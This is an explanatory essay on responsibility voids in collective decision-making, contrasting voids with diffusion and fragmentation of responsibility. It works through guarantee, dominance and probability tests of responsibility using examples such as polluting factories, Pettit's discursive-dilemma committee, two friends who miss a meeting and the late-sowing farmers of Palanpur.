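# Responsibility voids in collective decisions: can a harm come about with nobody responsible for it?

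## What a responsibility void is, and three tests for finding one

A responsibility void is an outcome that several people produce together through their choices, but for which none of them is individually responsible. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study voids, mostly where the outcome is a harm. They disagree about how often voids occur, in large part because they define individual responsibility differently.

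Two factories stand on the same river, and each decides whether to discharge its waste without knowing what the other will do. The river can absorb one discharge but not two. Both factories discharge, and the fish die. Each manager can truthfully say that the waste would have done no damage if the other factory had held back. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, take this example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. They hold both factories responsible because either one could have saved the fish by itself, so this case is not a responsibility void.

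They are a case of diffusion of responsibility, in which two or more people are each responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion is the opposite of a void, though it can feel similar to the victims. Jiang and Naumov describe a "circle of blame" in which each factory points to the other. Diffusion is also hard to design out. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that the only decision procedures free of diffusion are those that always end up handing the whole decision to one person.

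Fragmentation differs from a void in that people are responsible for the outcome, but different people are responsible for different features of it. For example, one member of a hiring committee may be responsible for the new colleague's sex and another for the colleague's field. Braham and van Hees (2018) introduced the term in *Voids or Fragmentation* and proved that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator.

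Computer scientists usually call a void a "responsibility gap", but that phrase has other uses. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, note that many authors use it for cases where the one who acted lacks moral agency, such as a small child, an animal or, often, an AI system. Da Silva (2024), in the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, uses it for any case where the leading theories can assign less responsibility than robust intuitions demand. In that sense, a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame, whereas a void requires that nobody be responsible at all.

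### From many hands to no hands

The modern discussion starts with the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe responsibility for it to any one of them. Thompson did not conclude that nobody was responsible. He thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to examine each official's own contribution and excuses.

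Decades later, in *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) still argues that investigators can take the search for responsible individuals much further than they usually do. But he adds that the damage from an oil spill or a banking collapse can exceed the sum of the individuals' faults. Such a case is a shortfall in Da Silva's sense, but not yet a void.

The philosopher Philip Pettit made the stronger claim in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an organisation can be fully responsible for something while its members all have excuses that the organisation lacks. This became known as the "problem of no hands". The two problems call for different remedies. A better inquiry will identify responsible people who are merely hard to find, but if there are no such people, the remedy has to be a different procedure or a different idea of who can bear responsibility.

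Writers do not always distinguish the problem of many hands from the problem of no hands. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors defined the problem of *many* hands as a situation in which the collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but no individual can, according to the review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. That is the no-hands problem under the older name. Duijf and Van De Putte explicitly separate the two problems in *The problem of no hands* (2021), and it seems wise to follow them.

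### What makes one person responsible

To look for a void, we first need to say what makes a person responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) sets out three conditions that most of the literature accepts in some form: the person acted autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Their later article gives an example of each condition failing. A sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess in the kitchen because they lacked agency. Someone who had no part in the assassination of President Kennedy is not responsible for his death because they made no causal contribution to it. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking their life is not responsible for the robbery because they had no reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees call an alternative "eligible"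 if one can reasonably demand it of the person. The choice of eligible alternatives matters because a theorist who rules out enough of them can clear almost anybody of responsibility.

Responsibility here means accountability for something that has already happened, not a duty to look after something in future. Whether someone is accountable for an outcome is also a separate question from whether they are a bad person.

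### Mechanisms

Whether someone had an alternative, and what that alternative would have achieved, depends on how individual choices combine. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns individual choices into a collective outcome. It can be a voting rule or an order of moves, and it can also be a fact of nature, like the amount of waste a river can absorb. When everyone chooses at once and there are only two people, a table is the easiest way to write it down:

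| | Factory B discharges | Factory B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A discharges** | fish die | fish live |
| **Factory A holds back** | fish live | fish live |

When people act in turn, a tree shows the decision better. Naumov and Tao draw one for the launch of American Minuteman II missiles. At the root, the President either orders a launch or doesn't. If the President orders one, the tree continues to a second point, where two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. The missiles launch only on the branch where the President gives the order and both officers turn their keys.

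Choosing what to include in the table or the tree already settles some questions about responsibility. If a houseplant dies because a neighbour forgot to water it, the Queen of England's failure to water it was in one sense just as decisive, yet nobody includes her in the table. Braham and van Hees discuss this old puzzle and draw a lesson from it about committees. A member who voted against a harmful motion looks innocent in a table of the final vote, but may be responsible in a larger table that includes the member's earlier decision to join a committee that could not have met otherwise. So any claim that an outcome is a void applies to a particular mechanism, and a critic can always ask what the modeller left out.

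### The guarantee test and the dominance test

All three tests below assume agency. They differ in how they define "could have done otherwise" when the result also depends on other people. Let *s* be the option a person took and *t* another option open to them. Let Safe(*s*) be the set of combinations of the other people's choices for which *s* avoids the harm, and define Safe(*t*) in the same way. For Factory A, Safe(discharge) contains only "B holds back", and Safe(hold back) contains both of B's options.

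Under the **guarantee test**, a person is responsible only if, at some point, they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. When everyone chooses once, at the same time, this means the person had an option *t* for which Safe(*t*) contains every combination of the others' choices. Naumov and Tao use this test, as do Jiang and Naumov and much recent work in computer science. It is their reading of a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated and attacked in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

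For trees, Naumov and Tao work backwards from the endpoints. They write win_a(*o*) for the set of points from which person *a* can force outcome *o*. Every endpoint with outcome *o* belongs to the set. An earlier point belongs if *a* has an action there that guarantees the next point is in the set. Person *a* is responsible for the final outcome if the path to it passed through a point from which *a* could have forced the opposite outcome.

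In the missile tree, the President and both officers are responsible if the missiles launch, because each could have vetoed the launch. But if an enemy attacks and the President declines to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the absence of a strike under the guarantee test. The President could not have guaranteed a strike, because an officer might have refused to turn a key, and neither officer could have guaranteed one. Naumov and Tao accept this as a genuine gap. The result is uncomfortable, because the President chose not to retaliate, and Naumov and Tao reply in a footnote that the President did "see to it" that no strike took place, but that this is a different kind of responsibility from the one they are studying.

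Under the **dominance test**, which requires less, a person is responsible if another option would have avoided the outcome in every situation where theirs would, and in at least one more. In symbols, there was an option *t* such that Safe(*s*) is a proper subset of Safe(*t*). Duijf and Van De Putte use this test for committee votes, adapting the philosopher John Horty's theory of obligation. They assume that voters know the rules, that every vote is eligible, and that nobody has any idea how the others are likely to vote, so it makes sense to compare options across everything the others might do. A person whose option no other option dominates has "maximally avoided" the outcome, which is all that anyone can ask of them.

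In the river example, each factory is responsible under both tests. Holding back saves the fish whatever the other factory does, which is enough for the guarantee test. Discharging saves them only if the other factory holds back, so holding back also dominates discharging.

In a simultaneous choice, anyone responsible under the guarantee test is also responsible under the dominance test. If some option *t* was certain to prevent the harm, then Safe(*t*) contains every combination of the others' choices. Since the harm did happen, Safe(*s*) lacks at least the combination they actually chose, so it is a proper subset of Safe(*t*). But someone can be responsible under the dominance test without being responsible under the guarantee test, as a vote will show.

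### Causes when there are more than enough of them

The third test needs an account of causation. The obvious one fails for groups: it says that an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose that three directors vote by simple majority on whether to release untreated waste, and all three vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the motion would still have passed by two to one, so on this account no director's vote caused the release. An outcome like this, with more causes than it needs, is called overdetermined.

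Thompson shows why it would be a mistake to stop there. Each director can argue that the motion would have passed anyway on the votes of the other two. This excuse clears one director only by shifting responsibility to the others. But if it is valid, it clears all three, and none of them is responsible.

The usual repair is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first stated and Richard Wright later named. An act is a NESS cause of an outcome if some set of conditions that actually held was enough for the outcome with the act in it, but not without it. The first and second directors' yes votes were together enough to pass the motion, however the third director voted, but the second director's vote alone was not enough. So the first director's vote was a cause of the release, and by the same reasoning so were the other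 two votes.

The test has a known weakness with conditional plans. Braham and van Hees describe two assassins, one of whom poisons the victim in the morning while the other waits with a gun, planning to shoot only if the victim has not been poisoned. The second assassin never fires, but the plan "shoot if the victim has not taken poison" is enough by itself to ensure a death. So if whole plans are entered in a table, the test counts the second assassin as a cause. They advise applying the test to what people actually did, with the order of moves laid out as a tree.

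### The probability test

Under the **probability test**, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act was a NESS cause of it and another eligible option had a lower chance of being one. Braham and van Hees, who devised the test, call the chance that an option will *not* be a cause its avoidance potential, written ρ (rho). To calculate ρ(*s*) for an option *s*, take every combination of choices the others might make, keep those in which *s* would not be a cause of the harm, and add up the probabilities the person assigns to them. A person whose act *s* was a cause is therefore responsible if some eligible alternative *t* has ρ(*t*) > ρ(*s*). The 2009 version counts combinations instead of adding probabilities, and includes only those that one could expect of rational players. *Voids or Fragmentation* uses probabilities, and sets eligibility aside by assuming that every alternative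 is reasonable.

Suppose Factory A thinks there is an even chance that B will discharge. If A discharges, its waste is a cause of the fish deaths exactly when B also discharges, so discharging has an avoidance potential of 1/2. Holding back never causes fish deaths, so its avoidance potential is 1. A is responsible because it discharged, its waste was a cause of the deaths, and it had a better option. B is also responsible if it thought the same about A.

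The exception is a case in which each factory was certain, on good grounds, that the other would hold back. Both options would then have had an avoidance potential of 1, and neither factory would be responsible for the deaths. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, because it comes from justified but false beliefs, and they consider the conditions for it peculiar, at least in committees. Both factories are therefore responsible under all three tests, provided that each thought there was some chance the other would discharge.

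Avoidance potential concerns a person's link to the harm, not the chance that the harm will happen. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with two snipers who fire at the same victim at the same moment. The first knows that the second is determined to shoot. The first sniper cannot save the victim but could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing, and under the probability test that is enough for responsibility.

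The tests disagree about the three directors. Suppose that each director thinks the other two will vote yes with probability 1/2, independently. A director who votes yes avoids being a cause only if both of the others vote no, so a yes vote has an avoidance potential of 1/4, compared with 1 for a no vote. All three directors are therefore responsible under the probability test. They are also responsible under the dominance test, since a no vote blocks the motion whenever a yes vote would and also when the other two split. Duijf and Van De Putte reach the same verdict about a unanimous committee in their own example, and they count their theory's ability to handle overdetermination in its favour. Under the guarantee test, none of the directors is responsible, because no director could guarantee stopping the motion by voting no. Naumov and Tao likewise conclude that the members of a three-member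 committee voting by paper ballot are never individually responsible for what it decides.

So three people can unanimously choose to poison a river, and whether the result is a void depends on the definition chosen beforehand. *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (Duijf, 2022) allows for this by modelling several conceptions of responsibility side by side. The guarantee test looks too lenient for assigning blame here, because under it every director can use a plea that Thompson showed cannot be valid for all of them. The test is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether anyone in a procedure has a dependable veto.

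The dominance test can err in the other direction, because Duijf and Van De Putte's definition has no causal condition. In another hypothetical river, Factory A's solvent kills fish by itself, while the dyes from B and C are deadly only in combination. A releases solvent, B releases dye, and C releases nothing. B's dye played no part in the deaths, and it fails the NESS test. But holding the dye back would have been at least as safe in every situation, and safer if A released nothing and C released dye. Under the dominance test, B is therefore responsible for deaths its dye did not cause. B is not responsible under the probability test or the guarantee test. One can perhaps say that B was reckless, but recklessness is a fault in the choice, whether or not any fish die.

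### Responsible and culpable

A person is culpable for a harm if they are responsible for it and have neither a justification nor an excuse. In the first river example, Factory A might have discharged because shutting down would have cut off the heating of a nearby hospital, and Factory B because a supplier had mislabelled a drum of chemicals as harmless and nobody at B could have known. Either factory could have kept the fish alive, so both are responsible under the guarantee test. But A has a justification and B has an excuse, so nobody is culpable and the death of the fish is a blameless harm.

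Such cases are still not voids, because a void is a harm for which nobody is responsible. A harm can also be blameless because the people responsible for it have a good defence. The people who fished the river can ask Factory A to defend its judgement about the hospital, though they may find the defence weak. In a void, nobody would owe them an answer. Braham and van Hees also see a practical drawback to voids, since a serious harm under a procedure without them always leaves somebody with a reason to act differently next time.

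The boundary between responsibility and culpability is less clear than these definitions suggest, because some excuses can also affect whether a person is responsible. Ignorance is one such excuse, since if B thought there was no chance of a discharge that could harm fish, the probability test may clear B before anyone asks about excuses. Danger can have the same effect. Braham and van Hees discuss a driver who surrenders a car to an armed carjacker, who then uses it in a bank robbery that injures bystanders. Refusing was not an eligible option, so on their account the driver is not responsible for the robbery, though someone else might say that the driver was responsible and had an excellent excuse. Braham and van Hees also hold that a person responsible for a bad outcome *should* have acted otherwise, which leaves very little difference between responsibility and culpability.

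One way to separate ineligibility from justification is to call an option ineligible only if nobody could reasonably demand it, such as risking one's life, and to treat every lesser sacrifice as a possible justification. By that rule the driver is not responsible, and the factory that kept the hospital warm is responsible but perhaps justified. Where to draw the line is a moral question that can't be settled with a table or tree, and some disputes about whether a harm is a void are about where to draw it.

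## The committee that approves what every member opposes

The best-known argument that responsibility voids exist comes from Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated*, and it depends on which votes one can reasonably demand of a person. Pettit imagines a firm owned by its employees, where a committee of three co-workers has to decide whether to impose a pay cut to finance a safety device for the work floor. The members vote on three questions rather than on the pay cut itself: whether the loss of pay is bearable, whether the device would be effective and whether the danger is serious. A simple majority decides each question, and the pay cut goes ahead if and only if all three answers are yes.

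| | Loss bearable? | Device effective? | Danger serious? | Pay cut justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **B** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **C** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each question gets two yes votes, so the pay cut goes ahead, although no member thinks it is justified. A direct vote on the pay cut would have failed three to none.

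With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the ballots are (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). Duijf and Van De Putte use the same ballots in an example of a committee deciding whether to interview someone for an academic job. The members judge whether the candidate is a good researcher, is a good teacher and will do their share of administration. Each member thinks the candidate fails one of these criteria, but the candidate still gets the interview.

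Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma, and legal theorists call it the doctrinal paradox. Da Silva mentions versions in which a jury decides on guilt or a university committee decides on tenure. It is a dilemma because deciding every question by majority vote would make the committee contradict itself by accepting all three conditions for the pay cut but rejecting the pay cut. To stay consistent, it has to override the majority on either the conclusion or one of the conditions.

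Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved an impossibility theorem about rules that accept every consistent set of individual judgements, give all members the same weight and treat every proposition alike. For some combinations of individual judgements, any such rule gives the group an incomplete or inconsistent collective view.

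The pattern does not depend on an unusual set of answers. If the members' answers were independent coin tosses, Pettit's committee would approve one proposal in eight. Of every 64 approved proposals, 42 would be opposed by at least two of the three members, including 6 opposed by all three. Real committee members hear the same evidence and tend to agree more often than they would by chance, so the true rate of such opposition is probably lower.

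### Pettit's case for the members

Suppose the spouses of the less-well-off workers think the pay cut unfair and want to know whom to blame. Pettit answers that they can blame only the firm as a whole, not any of the three members. Each member can truthfully say that they opposed the cut, and can add that they were in no position to see what the procedure was likely to do.

The philosopher David Copp makes a similar argument using a tenure committee. As Da Silva describes Copp's position, there can be a moral or rational fault that must lie somewhere, even though it cannot fairly be assigned to any member. Tenure is perhaps a better example than pay, because a professor who comes up for tenure has a claim to every member's honest professional opinion, and members who give theirs seem to have done what they owed.

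The members' opposition to the pay cut excuses them less than it seems to. Nobody asked them whether they supported it. They answered three questions, and each member gave two answers that helped the pay cut pass. A politician who votes for every clause of a bill and then complains about the law would get little sympathy, and it is not obvious that A deserves much more.

Ignorance is a stronger excuse, but it does not last. A member who knows the rule knows that a yes vote on any question can only help the pay cut pass, but cannot foresee which questions the others will doubt, and so whether three different objections will cancel one another out. That may excuse a committee the first time, but not after it has seen the rule produce a decision that nobody wanted. Somebody also chose the rule, and a decision tree that starts with that choice may include a person who is responsible. Pettit rules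 this out by supposing that nobody, including the chair, could have foreseen the effect.

### Voting no on everything

Braham and van Hees reply that every member had a better ballot available, which was to vote no on all three questions.

They point out that each member's ballot was a cause of the pay cut. Every question passed by two votes to one, so the pay cut needed all six yes votes. If A had voted no on the device, for example, the pay cut would have failed. A, B and C lack even the excuse of the three directors who unanimously released waste into a river, each of whom could say that the motion would have passed without them.

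To compare the ballots, suppose A has no idea how B and C will vote and treats each of their answers as a coin toss. If A votes yes on a question, it passes when at least one of the others votes yes, which has a probability of 3/4. If A votes no, it passes only when both of the others vote yes, which has a probability of 1/4. With the honest ballot (0,1,1), the chance that the pay cut goes ahead is therefore 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/64. With (0,0,0), it is 1/64.

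The probability test concerns A's chance of being a *cause* of the pay cut, which can be slightly smaller. If B and C both vote yes on everything, their votes are enough to pass the pay cut. If A's ballot contains a no, it is then not a necessary element of any sufficient set of ballots, so A is not a cause. The table counts each ballot as a single act.

| A's ballot | Chance that the pay cut goes ahead | Chance that the ballot is a cause of it |
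|---|---|---|
| Yes on all three | 27/64 | 27/64 |
| No on one | 9/64 | 8/64 |
| No on two | 3/64 | 2/64 |
| No on all three | 1/64 | 0 |

A's honest ballot has an avoidance potential of 56/64, and a ballot of three noes has one of 1. By symmetry, the same is true for B and C. So if a ballot of three noes is eligible, all three members are responsible under the probability test.

They are also responsible under the dominance test, because three noes would block the pay cut in every situation where the honest ballot would, and in some others. Duijf and Van De Putte reach the same conclusion as an instance of a general theorem about voting on criteria.

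Under the guarantee test, nobody is responsible. Even a member who voted no on everything would lose if the other two voted yes on everything, so no member could be sure of stopping the pay cut. But this result depends on the timing of the votes. Suppose the members announced their votes aloud in the order A, B, C instead of using paper ballots. When B spoke, A would already have voted no on whether the loss was bearable, so a second no from B would have blocked the pay cut whatever C did. C, speaking last, could have blocked it too. B and C would then be responsible under the guarantee test, and there would be no void.

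All of this assumes that members may vote against their own judgement. If only sincere votes are eligible, each member had only one option, so there is no alternative to compare it with, and the pay cut is a responsibility void under all three tests. Braham and van Hees accept this, and say that Pettit's claim fails as it stands only because he never specified whether insincere voting was eligible.

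Braham and van Hees, in their 2011 article on voids, call a void of this kind normative. Da Silva explains that they distinguish causal, epistemic and normative voids, according to which of the usual conditions for responsibility fails. Under the NESS test, a causal void cannot arise in a committee vote, since at least one member's ballot is always a cause of the decision. In a normative void, the members helped cause the decision and knew enough, but nobody could reasonably demand that they act differently. Braham and van Hees doubt that normative voids matter much in practice. They argue that a lot of voting is strategic, and that strategic voters may express opinions they do not hold.

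### Who may vote against their own judgement

That argument is convincing for a party conference but much less so for a court. Braham and van Hees themselves hesitate to apply it to questions of fact, especially when the committee was set up for its members' expertise. They hesitate less over questions of values and interests. Few people object when a voter abandons a favourite candidate who has no chance of winning, and van Hees and Keith Dowding have argued that strategic behaviour in such cases is a virtue.

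A juror is probably the hardest case for their reply. Suppose a jury answers separate questions about whether the accused committed the act, intended it and lacked a defence. A juror who is sure about the act but doubts the intention could give the accused extra protection by denying that the act took place. Some people might admire that, but the court made its jurors swear to follow the evidence, so it can hardly fault a juror for affirming the act when the evidence supports it.

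Judges have a further reason to be sincere, because other people use their findings. A judge who thinks a contract was valid, but votes that it was invalid to make sure the defendant wins, helps change what later litigants can expect from similar contracts. Similarly, if an engineer on a safety panel reports a sound valve as faulty to keep the plant closed for some other reason, somebody may replace the valve.

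Insincerity may still be eligible in some courts and on some panels. In Braham and van Hees's formal theory, which options are eligible depends on what everyone else is doing, and they allow that lying may become eligible if a serious wrong would otherwise follow. A juror who knows that the others are about to condemn an innocent person to death faces a different demand from one who fears an excessive fine. If so, the case for a normative void is strongest where the harm is modest, because it becomes more reasonable to demand a lie as the harm gets worse.

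They also suggest that one would not want to demand an insincere vote from someone who thinks such a vote is immoral. If they mean this as a general rule, it seems to me the least attractive part of their account.

Two members could cast identical ballots with identical effects, and only the one without scruples would be responsible. It seems better to ask what we can demand of anyone in the member's role, and to consider private scruples only when judging culpability.

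Pettit's committee is between a party conference and a jury. Its members are co-owners voting on their colleagues' pay and their own, and none has sworn an oath. But two of the three questions are factual, and only the question about what loss is bearable mostly concerns values and interests. Suppose members may answer that question strategically but may not lie about the danger or the device. B and C both voted that the loss was bearable, and either could have blocked the pay cut by voting no instead. A had already voted no on that question, and could have done more to stop the pay cut only by lying about a fact. So B and C are responsible under the dominance and probability tests, and A is not.

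The verdicts for a simultaneous vote are then as follows.

| | Any ballot is eligible | Members may be insincere only about the bearable loss | Only sincere ballots are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee test** | void | void | void |
| **Dominance test** | A, B and C responsible | B and C responsible | void |
| **Probability test** | A, B and C responsible | B and C responsible | void |

The middle column shows how much Pettit's argument has to assume. There is a void under the dominance or probability test only if insincerity is ineligible for every member on every question where switching their vote would have helped. If even one member could permissibly vote insincerely on one of those questions, there is no void.

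One can also argue that sincerity is a justification rather than a limit on what is eligible, since voting against one's own judgement about household budgets is far less to ask of someone than risking their life. On that view, B and C are responsible for the pay cut but may have a good defence, because they gave their colleagues an honest answer. The harm might be blameless, but there would be no responsibility void, and the spouses could ask B and C why candour on a ballot mattered more than the rent. The argument is much less plausible for a juror under oath.

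### What happens if everyone votes strategically

A demand on one member applies to all of them. If everybody met it, members who oppose the pay cut would vote no on all three questions and members who favour it would vote yes on all three, whatever they thought about each question. Each question would then get as many yes votes as the pay cut has supporters, so the procedure would amount to a direct vote on the pay cut.

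In Pettit's case, strategic voting would produce the result everyone wanted. But the record would show a unanimous finding that the danger was not serious, when two of the three members believed it was. The firm might later rely on that finding to decide whether to train its staff or buy insurance. Committees usually vote on separate questions to produce findings that other people can use, and strategic voting makes those findings unreliable.

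Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, uses this kind of behaviour to argue against the view that groups are agents in control of their own attitudes. Moen argues that group members interact strategically and can get the group to adopt judgements they know to be false. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, extends the argument to blame. Defenders of corporate responsibility reason that a group can act on attitudes that few or none of its members hold, so the members cannot be fully responsible for what it does. Moen replies that members' strategic behaviour gives them control over how the group forms its attitudes, so they are responsible for what the group does.

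This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the committee's decision was outside its members' control, since A, B and C each had some control over it. But control does not seem to be enough for responsibility. The juror who could have lied about the act also had some control over the verdict, and it was an open question whether anyone could reasonably demand that the juror lie. To show that the committee members were responsible, one must also show that strategic voting was eligible, and Braham and van Hees left their conclusion conditional on that point.

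A member who votes no on all three questions can also be responsible for a harm. Suppose the committee rejects the pay cut and a machine then injures a worker whom the device would have protected. The best ballot for avoiding a rejection is yes on all three questions, so under the dominance test, a member who voted no on everything is responsible for the rejection. A mixed ballot such as (0,1,1) is not the best ballot for avoiding either approval or rejection, so a member who casts it is responsible for whichever outcome turns out to be harmful.

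Duijf and Van De Putte acknowledge that members may have to vote untruthfully to avoid responsibility, and that their definition gives no special weight to a member's convictions. This is tolerable when a member already believes that a particular decision would be wrong, as all three of Pettit's members did, but much harder to accept when a member is undecided about the proposal and answers the questions as well as possible. An undecided member has no particular harm to avoid when voting, because the harm is identified only afterwards.

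### Members who were wrong

Frank Hindriks's 2009 critique of Pettit avoids the argument about strategic voting. According to Braham and van Hees, Hindriks assumes that voting for what is *true* is always an eligible option, whatever the voter believes. People with mistaken beliefs may therefore be answerable for their mistakes. A member who wrongly thought that the device would work could have voted no on it, and that vote would have been correct rather than tactical.

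The committee's rule gives the idea more force here. If the pay cut was wrong by the firm's own criteria, the true answer to at least one of the questions was no. But the pay cut went ahead, so a majority answered yes to that question. A wrong approval therefore always involves at least two members who made the same mistake. If the device was useless, A and C were wrong about it. If the spouses are right that the loss was more than the poorer households could bear, B and C were wrong about that, and A was right. The spouses can then complain to B and C, who are also the two members who could have blocked the pay cut by answering the question about the bearable loss insincerely.

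If all three true answers were instead yes, the pay cut met the firm's criteria, and each member was mistaken in opposing it. Anyone who still thinks the cut unjust disagrees with the criteria, and so with whoever chose them.

Pettit's supporters can answer that a mistake is not always a fault. Three competent engineers may study the best available tests of a device, conclude that it works and be wrong. Nobody could reasonably demand that they vote for a truth they had no evidence for. Hindriks's argument reduces the number of normative voids, because careless and self-serving errors no longer count as excuses, but it leaves voids where at least two members took proper care and were still wrong about the same question. However, a careful person deciding alone can also be misled by the evidence and cause harm, so the discursive dilemma probably has little to do with these remaining voids.

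Members of many committees can also object before they vote. In Duijf and Van De Putte's version, the members share their opinions before combining them, so anyone who looks at the whole table at that point can see that all three oppose the decision they are about to make. A member could point this out and propose a direct vote, or ask the others to reconsider the question that divides them. Objecting is sincere and takes very little effort, so it is hard to see why it would be ineligible. If an objection might stop the decision and could never help it pass, then objecting dominates keeping quiet, and the members who kept quiet are responsible under the dominance test even if every vote had to be sincere.

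The members lose this option if they answer separately and somebody else combines their answers, as when a jury answers a list of questions without knowing how the judge will use them. Pettit's plea of ignorance is then at its strongest, since the jurors do not even know the rule. But the person who wrote the list knows the rule and could have asked the jurors one more question.

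## Two friends who go to different meeting places

Pettit's committee produces a void only if some ballots are off limits. Braham and van Hees also describe a void that needs no such restriction. In their example, two friends, here called Ruth and Paul, have an appointment but forgot to discuss where to meet. There are two equally likely venues, Grand Central Station and Café Central, and each friend has to pick one without knowing the other's choice. Ruth goes to the station and Paul goes to the café.

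| | Paul goes to the station | Paul goes to the café |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth goes to the station** | they meet | they miss each other |
| **Ruth goes to the café** | they miss each other | they meet |

All three tests leave a responsibility void, because neither friend is responsible for the missed meeting under any of them. Neither friend is responsible under the guarantee test, because neither venue ensures a meeting whatever the other friend does. Neither venue dominates the other, because each leads to a meeting only if the other friend goes there too. Under the probability test, both choices helped cause the missed meeting, but each venue had an avoidance potential of 1/2, so neither friend had a better option.

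Ruth is still responsible for being at the station, and Paul for being at the café. Nobody is responsible for the combination.

In the votes discussed so far, a no vote could never help a proposal pass, so voting no was always the best choice for a member who wanted to avoid approving it. Ruth has no best venue, because the right one depends on where Paul goes. This would not matter if Paul could see where she went before he chose, since he could then guarantee that they met. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) likewise concludes, in discussing three polluting factories, that simultaneous choice is probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility.

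### When one venue is likelier

Let *p* be the probability Ruth assigns to Paul going to the station. For her, going to the station then has an avoidance potential of *p*, and going to the café has an avoidance potential of 1 − *p*. Since she went to the station, she is responsible for the missed meeting if *p* is below 1/2. Paul, who went to the café, is responsible if he thought Ruth was more likely than not to go to the station.

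| Ruth's estimate that Paul will choose the station | Paul's estimate that Ruth will choose the station | Responsible under the probability test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | nobody |
| 60% | 60% | Paul |
| 40% | 40% | Ruth |
| 40% | 60% | both |
| 60% | 40% | nobody |

In the last row, each friend acts on a best guess about where the other will go, and they end up in different places. Perhaps Ruth remembers that Paul usually comes by train, and Paul remembers that Ruth likes the café. There is again a void. Under the other two tests, every row has a void because those tests don't use probabilities.

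The second row changes if Ruth knows that Paul thinks she will probably choose the station. She should then expect him to go there too, with a probability well above 60 per cent. If Paul can reason in the same way, his trip to the café was a worse mistake than it appears from the table.

The probability test also has a sharp cutoff. Paul, who went to the café, is responsible for the missed meeting if he thought it 51 per cent likely that his friend would go to the station, but not if he thought it 50 per cent likely. Few people know their own expectations that precisely. One could make the test more gradual by treating the difference between the two avoidance potentials as a degree of responsibility. The difference is 2 percentage points for an estimate of 51 per cent and 20 points for an estimate of 60 per cent.

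### Certain and wrong

Suppose instead that Paul sent Ruth a message naming the station, and later sent another changing the place to the café. His phone showed the second message as delivered, but it never arrived. Ruth is certain that Paul will be at the station, and Paul is certain that Ruth will be at the café. Each has good grounds, gives no probability to their missing each other, and chooses an option with an avoidance potential of 1. This is an epistemic void, like the one that arises when each factory is wrongly certain that the other will hold back.

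Crossed guesses of 60 per cent are not quite the same as false beliefs. Ruth allowed a 40 per cent chance that Paul would be at the café, and an estimate like that can be sound even when the less likely thing happens. In the original example, neither friend has a false belief, and both fully understand the problem they face. So that void is not epistemic, and it is not normative either, since both venues were eligible.

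Braham and van Hees dismiss epistemic voids in committees as too peculiar to matter, but concede that this argument is not very convincing elsewhere. The tables suggest why. A director who votes to release waste escapes responsibility under the probability test only if certain that the vote will not be a cause of the release, because with the slightest doubt a no vote has the higher avoidance potential. Ruth can seriously doubt Paul's message and still escape, because the station remains her better option until she thinks the café more likely. Outside committees, people also rely on timetables, messages and habits all the time, often without knowing who else is relying on what.

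### A coordination failure that keeps people poor

Coordination failures deserve attention even though a missed appointment is a small misfortune, because the results in the table don't depend on the stakes. If Ruth had been carrying medicine that Paul needed that night, there would still be a void under all three tests.

Braham and van Hees take a real example of a serious coordination failure from the economist Samuel Bowles's book *Microeconomics* (2004). Farmers in the Indian village of Palanpur sow their winter crops several weeks after the date that would give the largest harvest. They know this, but nobody wants to sow first, because birds would quickly eat the seeds on a lone plot. Bowles asked a sharecropper whether a large group of farmers had ever agreed to sow early on the same day. The man replied, "If we knew how to do that, we would not be poor." The blog post *if we knew how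 to do that we would not* (2007) reproduces Bowles's passage.

The farmers are in what game theorists call a Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all take the risky option, but anyone who takes it alone does worst. Sharecropping itself, in which a tenant pays the landowner with part of the crop, does not cause the problem.

That makes the farmers' problem different from the friends' problem, and the tests give different results. If the harm is that the village misses the larger harvest because too few people sow early, no farmer could have prevented it alone, so there is a void under the guarantee test. But one more early sower can only bring the village closer to the larger harvest, so sowing early dominates sowing late. Sowing early also has an avoidance potential of 1, since a farmer who does so is never a cause of the shortage of early sowers. Under the dominance and probability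 tests, everyone who sowed late is therefore responsible, provided that sowing early was an eligible option.

It probably wasn't. Bowles writes that most of the families had lost a child to malnutrition or to illnesses long forgotten elsewhere. Nobody could reasonably demand that such a family let the birds eat its seed in the hope that the neighbours would follow. If so, Palanpur is a void under all three tests, but a normative one, more like the jury under oath than like Ruth and Paul. Braham and van Hees do not draw this distinction. They treat every alternative as reasonable, so under their own test the farmers would be responsible for missing the larger harvest.

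The example does support their broader point that coordination failures can be serious. They leave open how often this happens.

### Reasoning as a team

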